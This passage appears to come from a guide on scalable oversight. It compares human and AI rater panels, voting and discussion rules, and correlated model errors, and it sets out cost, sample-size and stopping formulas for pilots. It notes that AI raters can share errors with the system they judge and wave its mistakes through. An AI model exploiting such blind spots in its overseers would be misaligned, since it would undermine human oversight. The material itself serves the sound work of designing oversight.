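AI models are cheaper than people and available at any hour, so a developer might want to replace human raters with them or add them to a human panel. Like lay people, these models would often be weaker than the AI system they judge. Carro and colleagues gave eight such models the same kind of statements and AI debates that they gave their human participants.

Without special instructions, the five larger models chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading a debate, compared with about 48% for people. The facts were probably in the models' training data, which would make the models useful raters for claims like these. But scalable oversight is about questions whose answers raters don't already know, and this comparison doesn't measure how well the models would judge those.

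To imitate misinformed raters, the researchers instructed some models to hold the false general belief about a topic and others to hold the true one. The models given the false belief usually chose the false specific statement too.

Some small models favoured whichever argument came first. Without any assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time after a debate in which the argument for the true statement came first, but only 42% when it came second. Gemma 3 4B dropped from 68% to 27%. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, showed no such effect. Voting can't fix this bias because copies of a small model would all lean the same way. A developer should therefore show them each item in both orders and distrust any verdict that changes.

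### Votes, discussion and forced agreement

Carro and colleagues used panels of three or seven AI raters. Half the panels had a majority of one for the true belief, and half for the false belief. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The rest mixed five models, and each member had a persona, an invented set of traits such as religion, race and political affiliation. In a discussion, members stated their main points, replied to one another and then gave a final verdict.

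| Panel and procedure | Members | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, majority vote | 3 | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Copies, majority vote | 7 | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| Copies, confidence-weighted vote | 3 | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Copies, confidence-weighted vote | 7 | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| Copies, discussion | 3 | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Copies, discussion | 7 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
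| Copies, discussion with forced agreement | 3 | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Different models, discussion | 3 | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Different models, discussion | 7 | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The figures for votes and forced agreement count panel verdicts, while those for the other discussions count individual answers.

The debate did not significantly improve the results of either voting rule, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The averages are near 50% mostly because half the panels were designed to have a misinformed majority. After the debate, three-member votes were right 95% of the time when most members had started with the true belief and 12% when most had started with the false one. Human votes were right 83% and 42% of the time in the same two cases, so they depended much less on initial beliefs.

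Weighting by confidence did change the seven-member verdicts, raising accuracy from 21% to 43% on panels with a misinformed majority but lowering it from 92% to 81% on the others. At those rates, weighting improves overall accuracy only if more than about a third of panels have a misinformed majority. A developer can't rely on the models' confidence to identify those panels, because the models were more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, whether or not the belief was true.

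Forced agreement reduced accuracy the most, from 49.0% to 44.0%. Of the 386 panels, 24 lost a correct majority verdict and five gained one. The scoring may explain part of the drop, because the roughly 16 panels that failed to agree counted as wrong. If all of them had started with a correct majority verdict, they would account for two-thirds of the 24 losses.

### Which members gave way

Requiring panels to agree put pressure on the minority. On panels of three copies, 54% of members who were in the minority after the debate gave up their answer when the panel had to agree, compared with 25% when it didn't. Members of the majority switched only 5% and 8% of the time in those two conditions.

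When agreement was optional, 26% of minority members with the true belief abandoned the correct answer, while 18% of those with the false belief adopted it. That gap could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that being right made minority members less likely to switch. On seven-member panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with 11% abandoning the correct answer and 28% adopting it. The difference between these panels and panels of seven copies of one model is unlikely to be due to chance.

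This explains why discussion helped the seven-member mixed panels. Their accuracy fell from 61.3% to 58.3% after the debate, then rose to 64.3% after the discussion, a net gain of only three percentage points. The cause of the benefit is also unclear, because the mixed panels differed from the others in both models and personas.

Assigned false beliefs took hold least well on the mixed panels, and this difference may matter more than the other two. It is probably why those panels were more accurate from the start. They may have contained more members who still knew the right answer and could pass it on. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting on mixed panels, so a developer can't tell whether discussion was more accurate than counting the same members' votes would have been.

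### Errors that models share

Carro and colleagues planted the false beliefs, so their panels don't show how often models naturally make the same mistake. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Consensus is Not Verification* with five open models from three families. They collected 25 answers from each model to each of 335 yes-or-no questions about general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training. The models answered the questions instead of judging another system's answers.

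The researchers compared a single answer with five ways of combining many: a majority vote, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. No method was consistently better than a single answer, though some helped in places. For example, a majority vote raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% on general facts. On future events, single and combined answers were all right about 50% of the time. On the expert questions, single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time, depending on the model. These figures are rough because there were just 35 questions, but they are clearly worse than a coin toss, and voting did not reliably improve them.

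Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame correlated errors. Models learn from overlapping text and are trained in similar ways, so they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Drawing more answers from one model adds little variety. When the researchers increased the setting that controls randomness, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. Different models also make the same mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, when several models were wrong about the same problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. This is stronger evidence of correlated errors than agreement on yes-or-no questions, where there is only one wrong answer.

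Models agreed even on meaningless questions. The researchers had them choose A, B, C or D in response to 10,000 strings of random characters, and some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, but we can't tell from a shared habit of picking letters how often models will make the same mistake about contract law.

The commonsense results fit the explanation less well. One model's individual answers were right 65% of the time on average, but its majority verdicts were right only 41% of the time. A model that kept repeating the same mistake would show little difference between the two figures. The result resembles the worst case for a majority vote described earlier, in which the correct answer repeatedly falls just short of a majority on harder questions.

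As on human panels, shared errors make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose five AI raters are each right 80% of the time, but they all give one shared answer on half the items and err independently on the rest. A unanimous vote is then right 85% of the time, compared with 99.9% if all their errors were independent.

AI raters can share errors with the system they judge as well as with each other. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and others, 2025), cited by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If the system calls the two-acre clause an affirmative covenant because of a confusion in its training data, raters with similar training may accept the answer for the same reason.

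### Where discussion between models helped

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, report more encouraging results. They put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a simulated chatroom based on the human experiments described earlier. Each model first answered privately, then the three exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds and tried to agree.

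In one study, AI models estimated the number of plastic disks in a photographed jar. The groups' agreed estimates were more accurate than the average of their members' first estimates. They were also more accurate than estimates that models revised after seeing the others' numbers without talking, so discussion helped more than sharing numbers alone. The estimates were still poor, with the typical error falling from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5, which is like guessing 100 for a jar of 250.

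In another study, the models rated 100 papers submitted to an AI conference, which had accepted half of them for a talk and rejected the other half. Discussion again reduced the error slightly. The study measured error against the human reviewers' decisions, which can be wrong. The models also forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup, and in 31 cases the forecasts from groups that talked were closer to the outcome than the separate forecasts.

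Copies of one model gained nothing from discussion, either on the jars or on a sample of 20 papers. This matches the result for seven-member panels in the study by Carro and colleagues, though the two studies are not fully independent because Barrera-Lemarchand worked on both. The models here had no personas, which makes it more likely that the gains from discussion came from using different models.

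### Why the findings differ

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled their models' separate answers without letting the models discuss them, so their results apply only to pooling. Pooling alone did not make use of the differences between models, even when the pool included all five. In the chatroom, a model could explain its answer and another could object.

The type of answer also matters, because an estimate or rating can move closer to the truth without changing the verdict, as in the road-tunnel example. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed panels in Carro and colleagues' study chose between two statements and also gained from discussion.

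The models' training data may also have been more useful for the football forecasts than for the yes-or-no ones. Even old data can show which team is stronger, and the favourites won 35 of the 44 events.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found, largely in agreement with the other study, that the best single model was more accurate than the mixed groups on jars, papers and football. Google's model was the most accurate on jars and football, and Anthropic's on papers, so the researchers argue that a mixed group is useful when nobody can tell in advance which model is best. A developer who has test items with known answers can often identify the best model, and may then do better using it alone than combining three.

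### Decision rules and structure for AI discussions

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven rules for ending a discussion among AIs. Four were forms of voting, and the other three ended the discussion once a majority, more than two-thirds or all of the AIs agreed. The main experiment used three copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, each with a different expert persona.

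On average, consensus scored 2.8 percentage points higher than voting on tests of knowledge and 13.2 points lower on tests of reasoning. The reasoning gap comes almost entirely from two of the three tests. Voting scored 55% and consensus 28% on murder mysteries, but they were only 0.2 points apart on another reasoning test. Voting panels had to talk for three rounds before voting, while consensus panels stopped after 1.4 rounds on average, often before anyone had properly challenged the first answer.

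Judging factual statements resembles a knowledge test, but voting beat forced agreement by almost ten points in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, so a developer can't choose a decision rule from the type of question alone. Letting members approve as many answers as they like looks unsuitable for AI raters. When Kaesberg and colleagues tried this rule, 59% of the discussions ended without a decision because the models tended to approve everything.

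*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a structured discussion among four AI agents with different roles, such as challenging assumptions or combining ideas. The agents think independently before they interact, label each contribution as a proposal, a challenge or one of 12 other types, and record any remaining dissent. On 40 non-routine tasks, this procedure scored 0.95 points higher for quality than free debate, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.54.

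Although structure improved the discussion, a single model working alone still scored 0.60 points higher overall and processed about one sixty-second as much text. The structured groups did beat every alternative on hidden-profile tasks, where each agent has only part of the information. AI raters who all read the same answer aren't in that position, but they would be if a developer gave each of them a different part of a long document to check. Many of Prakash's tasks, such as policy analysis, call for judgement, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate verdict.

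### People and models on the same panel

Mixed panels could combine the accuracy of models with the variety of people's mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment from *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) with crowds of 2 to 16 members. Crowds that included both people and models did better than crowds of either alone. The models were more accurate individually, but the people differed more from one another.

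Adding people to an AI rater can improve a majority vote if they are accurate enough and make different mistakes. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. Adding two copies that always make the same mistakes leaves the vote at 80%. Adding two people who make independent errors and are each right 75% of the time raises it to 86%, but if they are each right only 60% of the time, it falls to 74%. In this example, the people improve the vote only if each is right more than two-thirds of the time. Less accurate people could still help if their votes had less weight or if there were more of them.

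Discussion between people and models has produced weaker results. Carro and colleagues had 105 people read an AI debate, answer privately and then join a chat with two AI models, without telling them who the other members were. Each model argued for a different statement. The share of correct answers rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, as nine people switched to the correct statement and six switched away from it. A change this small could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 71 to 76.

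The models became less accurate during these chats. Accuracy fell from 99% to 88% for models with the true belief and from 33% to 24% for those with the false belief. The two models agreed in only about a third of the rooms, so the human member would usually have had the deciding vote if the researchers had counted votes. The arrangement was also closer to a second AI debate than to a panel whose members say what they think, and it doesn't show what would happen if the models argued for their own conclusions.

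### Using models to predict what people will do

A developer might also use AI models in place of lay raters to find out which procedure works before paying anyone. The models with assigned beliefs allow a rough check of this idea, because people and models read debates from the same set. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4 with the 92 people who only read a debate.

| Measure | People before | People after | Model before | Model after |
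|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the true general belief | 62% | 70% | 91% | 93% |
| Accuracy with the false general belief | 20% | 44% | 13% | 8% |
| Average confidence | 58 | 68 | 85 | 81 |

A developer who relied on the model would have concluded that debate makes misinformed raters slightly less accurate and everyone less confident. Among people, accuracy in the misinformed group more than doubled and confidence rose. The gain in that group isn't statistically significant by itself, but the gain for all 92 people is.

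The assigned beliefs also influenced the models more than real beliefs influenced people. Models chose the specific statement that matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Carro and colleagues were not trying to predict human behaviour, and they acknowledge that their instructions may have confused the models by asking them both to keep a perspective and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons.

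The forecast depended on the choice of model. Given the same false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% after the debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. A developer would need a pilot with human raters to tell which simulation resembled people.

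## Choosing a procedure and testing it before use

A pilot with human raters costs money, so a developer should first work out what each procedure would have to achieve. Suppose five raters each spend two minutes reading an item and voting, ten minutes discussing it and one minute voting again. That is 65 minutes of paid time, enough for 32 separate votes at two minutes each. An odd number avoids ties, so a fair test would compare the discussion with 31 separate votes.

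### What a discussion has to beat

If 31 raters make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 87% of the time. A majority of the five raters in the discussion starts at 68%, so discussion would have to add 19 percentage points to match the 31 votes. With the earlier mixture of 70% ordinary and 30% misleading items, a majority of 31 is right only 70% of the time and a majority of five 66%, so a discussion that adds five points is the better choice.

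| Items | Five votes | 31 votes | Discussion in which one knower persuades everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of raters know the answer, the rest guess | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 70% ordinary, 30% misleading | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| 20% know the answer, the rest are right 30% of the time | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

In the first row, even a perfect discussion does slightly worse than 31 votes. In the last row, several of the 31 voters almost certainly know the answer, but the others outvote them.

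Real discussions do worse than the figures in that last column. In the experiment by Burdea and Woon, groups of five that chatted were right on 83% of easy statements and 44% of hard ones. Individuals who didn't chat were right 77% and 33% of the time, so a majority vote of 31 of them, each voting separately, would get nearly every easy statement right and about 2% of the hard ones. At those rates, discussion does better than voting only if more than about 29% of the items are hard. This is a rough guide, because the chats were short and involved no AI answers, but it suggests that a developer should estimate the share of misleading items before paying for discussions.

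### Stopping when one side is far enough ahead

A developer who chooses separate votes doesn't have to buy the same number for every item. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, analyse a rule that collects votes one at a time and stops when one verdict leads by a fixed margin. With a margin of two, voting can end at 2–0, 3–1, 4–2 and so on. If p is the chance that a vote is correct, φ is p/(1 − p) and d is the margin, then:

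accuracy = φ^d / (1 + φ^d)

average number of votes = d × (φ + 1)/(φ − 1) × (φ^d − 1)/(φ^d + 1)

For raters who are right 60% of the time, φ is 1.5. A margin of five votes gives an accuracy of 0.88 and takes 19 votes on average, or 38 minutes of paid time. The fixed panel of 31 takes 62 minutes and gives an accuracy of 0.87.

The researchers also tried the rule on real votes, using 108 images that 39 online workers had each sorted into one of two classes. They drew votes at random from this record and, with a margin of two, reached 70.8% accuracy using an average of 3.41 votes. A fixed panel of five was equally accurate but needed an average of 3.86 votes, even when counting stopped as soon as one side had three, so the margin rule used about 12% fewer votes.

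On about a third of the images, most workers were wrong, and a wider margin makes a wrong verdict on such an image more likely. Only 36% of workers classified one image correctly. According to the formulas, raising the margin from two to six would cut the accuracy on that image from 24% to 3% and raise the average number of votes from under four to 20. A developer should therefore set a maximum, perhaps seven votes, and send any item still undecided at that point to an expert. This saves money on close votes, but it doesn't catch items on which raters quickly agree on the wrong verdict.

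These simulations don't test how well the rule works when raters influence one another, because random draws make the votes on each image independent. In a separate simulation, Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis gave each vote a 30% chance of copying the previous one. Accuracy dropped to 88%, compared with the 96% that the formula predicted.

### Whether better raters are worth their price

The same formulas can help in choosing which raters to hire. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis describe a bank whose staff check alerts about possible money laundering. Junior investigators are right 74.7% of the time and senior ones 84.0%, but a senior vote costs 50% more. To reach 98% accuracy, the juniors need a margin of four votes and the seniors a margin of three.

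| Investigators | Margin | Predicted accuracy | Average votes | Cost, in junior votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 3 | 96.3% | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| Junior | 4 | 98.7% | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| Senior | 2 | 96.5% | 2.74 | 4.10 |
| Senior | 3 | 99.3% | 4.35 | 6.53 |

The senior investigators cost less at either level of accuracy because they need fewer votes. But the predictions are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that every alert is equally difficult. If even 5% of the alerts are ones that most investigators get wrong, no margin can produce 98% accuracy.

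A developer should make the same comparison between lay raters and experts. At £17.50 an hour, the 65-minute discussion costs about £19. The same money would pay for nine minutes with a lawyer who charges £120 an hour, which may be enough for the covenant item.

### How to ask the question

The form of the question affects cost and results. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six ways of evaluating texts written by AI models. Four produced numbers: scoring each text on a five-point scale, agreeing or disagreeing that it met a criterion, picking the best and worst of four texts, and comparing texts in pairs. The other two were spoken and written comments. Twenty participants, five for each numerical method, judged eight short texts by four models, including GPT-4. They could see the source passage, so the task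 required careful reading more than specialist knowledge.

| Method | Average time | Pay per person |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 26 minutes | €5.29 |
| Agree or disagree | 33 minutes | €6.52 |
| Best and worst of four | 38 minutes | €7.65 |
| Pairs | 61 minutes | €12.28 |

Pairs took longest because eight texts make 28 pairs. The researchers also estimated how many people each method would need to detect differences between the texts reliably. The five-point scale would need 13 people, at a total cost of €69, and pairs would need 187, at €2,297. Each estimate is based on only five participants, so the real gap could be much smaller. Agreement between raters also matters, and Gienapp and colleagues found that it was higher for pairs than for single scores.

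All four numerical methods ranked GPT-4 first overall and Mistral last, but the order of the two models in between depended on the method. A developer who only needs to find a clear winner may get the same answer from any of them, but the ranking of closely matched models could depend on the form of the question.

The spoken comments revealed problems that the scores couldn't show. Nearly half the participants found it hard to judge whether a text was "honest", and some didn't know whether to compare it with the source passage or with the question it was meant to answer. Two of the five people who had to choose between agreeing and disagreeing wanted an option such as "partly true". Before a pilot, a developer should watch a few raters work through some items aloud and reword whatever confuses them, because otherwise the pilot may measure how well raters understood the instructions.

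### Running the pilot

A pilot should use the procedures exactly as the developer would run them later:

1. Choose items that resemble the real ones and have an expert check them all. Include plausible wrong answers that the AI system actually gave, because raters may find invented mistakes easier to spot.
2. Ask every rater for a private verdict, a confidence figure and a short reason before any contact with other raters.
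3. Assign raters to procedures at random, and put every item through each procedure with different people. If raters choose for themselves, the discussion may attract the more confident ones.
4. Score the final verdicts, and group the results by how many panel members were right at first, including none.
5. Record all the paid time, including the coordinator's work and any waiting, and ask for confidence again at the end.

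The fourth step matters because an overall figure can hide opposite effects. The table shows invented results for 200 discussions among panels of five.

| Members right at first | Panels | Majority right before discussion | Majority right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 26 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
| 4 | 56 | 56 | 53 |
| 5 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| All | 200 | 132 (66%) | 146 (73%) |

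Discussion corrected 24 verdicts and made ten correct ones wrong. Most of those ten came from panels where a bare majority had first chosen the right verdict, so the developer might look at how members of that majority were persuaded to change their minds. When no member was right at first, only one panel in 14 reached the right verdict after discussion. If more panels start with no member right on the real items than on the pilot items, accuracy will be lower than 73%.

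As with repeated voting, the pilot should also include some raters who spend the extra time reconsidering alone.

### How many items a pilot needs

When two procedures judge the same items, only the items that exactly one of them gets right help show which is better. Suppose these make up 20% of items, and one procedure is five percentage points more accurate overall. The more accurate procedure alone is then right on 12.5% of items, and the other alone is right on 7.5%.

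With 625 items, those shares come to about 78 and 47. If the procedures were equally good, chance would typically produce a gap of about 11 between the two counts, so a gap of 31 would be convincing. In a smaller pilot, chance could easily hide the difference. The general formula for the number of items is:

n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − g²))² / g²

Here D is the share of items on which exactly one procedure is right, and g is the difference in accuracy. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual standards of a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size g.

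| Difference in accuracy | Exactly one is right on 20% of items | Exactly one is right on 30% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 625 | 940 |
| 10 points | 155 | 235 |
| 15 points | 70 | 105 |

Putting 625 items through both the discussion and the 31 separate votes would take about 1,320 hours and cost about £23,000 at £17.50 an hour, before paying the experts. Few developers will spend that much to detect a five-point difference. A pilot of 155 items costs about £5,700 and can detect a ten-point difference, which may be the smallest gain that would justify scheduling discussions. If the pilot finds no clear difference, the developer should choose the procedure that is easier to run, but should not conclude that the two are equally accurate.

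Comparing a panel's first and final votes takes fewer items because most verdicts don't change. If only 10% change, about 310 items are enough to detect a five-point difference. This comparison shows whether the final vote is better than the first, but not whether the money would have been better spent on 31 votes.

### Why five votes from a discussion are not five observations

The formula uses the number of items, not the number of raters. If 100 panels of five each discuss and then vote unanimously, the developer has 500 votes but only 100 independent results, because one persuasive member may have decided all five votes on a panel. Counting all 500 as independent makes the margin of error less than half what it should be, so a chance difference can look real.

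Panels that don't end unanimously fall in between. A common approximation divides the number of votes by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the panel size and r is the correlation between members' results. With five members and a correlation of 0.5, 500 votes count as about 167 independent ones.

Carro and colleagues dealt with this problem by treating each chat room as a unit. For each room, they calculated the net change in the number of correct answers. They then repeatedly reversed the sign of the change in randomly chosen rooms to see how large a total change chance alone could produce. A developer can use the same test on the results of a pilot.

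Separate votes on one item aren't independent observations of a procedure, since all the voters read the same AI answer. Verdicts on different items can also be dependent if one panel judges them all, because a domineering member could affect every verdict. The developer should therefore reshuffle the panels regularly. Verdicts on fifty items about covenants may likewise all depend on one misconception, so a pilot should cover many topics.

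### Signs that a procedure is failing

Four warning signs can appear in a pilot even when overall accuracy looks acceptable.

| Warning sign | How to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't | Compare both before and after discussion | Drop the discussion, or set a new confidence cut-off from the final answers |
| Correct minorities switch | Count switches in each direction | Keep the first votes, make the final vote private and stop requiring agreement |
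| Panels repeat the AI's errors | Compare the panel with a rule that accepts every answer | Hide the AI's explanation until raters have written their own answer, or use experts |
| Panels are unanimous on wrong items | Read the unanimous mistakes | Correct the shared misconception and have experts check a random sample |

Overall accuracy can change little even when many people switch answers. When Carro and colleagues had 80 people question a single AI system, accuracy fell by only two or three points, but 18 people switched from the right answer to the wrong one and 16 switched the other way.

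A developer can't count on confidence to keep a correct minority from giving in to the majority. On the AI panels in the same study, minority members who had been given the true belief were somewhat more confident than those given the false one (81.5 versus 78.7), but they gave in at least as often. If a discussion turns a 3–2 vote into a 5–0 vote for the other answer, the developer should show an expert the reasons the original majority wrote down at the start.

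Unanimous mistakes are the hardest to notice in use, because a developer who sends only split votes to experts will never see them. In the image simulations by Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, verdicts that ended 2–0 were right 84% of the time, not much better than the 80% for those that ended 4–2. Both figures are probably too high. They come from a table covering about 80,000 of the 108,000 simulated votes, and across all 108,000, verdicts with a margin of two were right only 71% of the time.

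Checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts is therefore worth the expense. If 10% of them are wrong, a sample of 50 is almost certain to include at least one mistake. If an expert finds no mistakes in the sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### When to refer an item, leave it out or report the split

A panel can refer an item to an expert instead of giving a verdict. Whether to pay for the expert depends on the price of the check and the harm a wrong verdict would do. If a check costs £20 and a wrong verdict costs the developer £100, the check pays for itself whenever the panel's verdict has less than an 80% chance of being right, assuming the expert is always correct. The estimate of that chance should come from the pilot, since neither the raters' confidence nor the size of the majority is a reliable substitute.

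If an expert would cost more than an item is worth, the developer can leave the item out of the training data, but this shrinks the dataset. Among people who had read an AI debate in the study by Carro and colleagues, keeping only answers given with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. A cut-off of 85 discarded nearly three-quarters of the answers and raised accuracy by only one more percentage point. A developer should choose the lowest cut-off that gives acceptable accuracy, and report the share of items that passed it.

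Leaving items out is riskier in an evaluation. Items that raters are unsure about tend to be hard, and the AI system may do worse on them too. If the developer drops them, the score will measure how well the system handles the easier items.

For some items, the vote split is more useful than a single label. A developer can train a model on a probability instead of "right" or "wrong", but the raw share of votes is a poor estimate of that probability for a factual item. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis show that the correct probability depends on what the developer expected beforehand. If the developer expects the majority to be wrong as often as right on new items, and by similar margins, even a 5–0 vote leaves a 50% chance that the majority is right.

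Suppose the developer expects about two-thirds of raters to be right on average, but thinks the share on a particular item could be anywhere from none to all. Under one standard way of modelling that expectation, the formula reduces to (a + 1)/(n + 2), where a is the number of votes for the majority's verdict and n is the total number of votes. The majority's verdict has a 57% chance of being right after a 3–2 vote, 71% after a 4–1 vote and 86% after a 5–0 vote. The developer can replace these figures with pilot results once there are enough panels with each split.

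On matters of taste, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving user, the developer should just record the vote counts and the raters' reasons.
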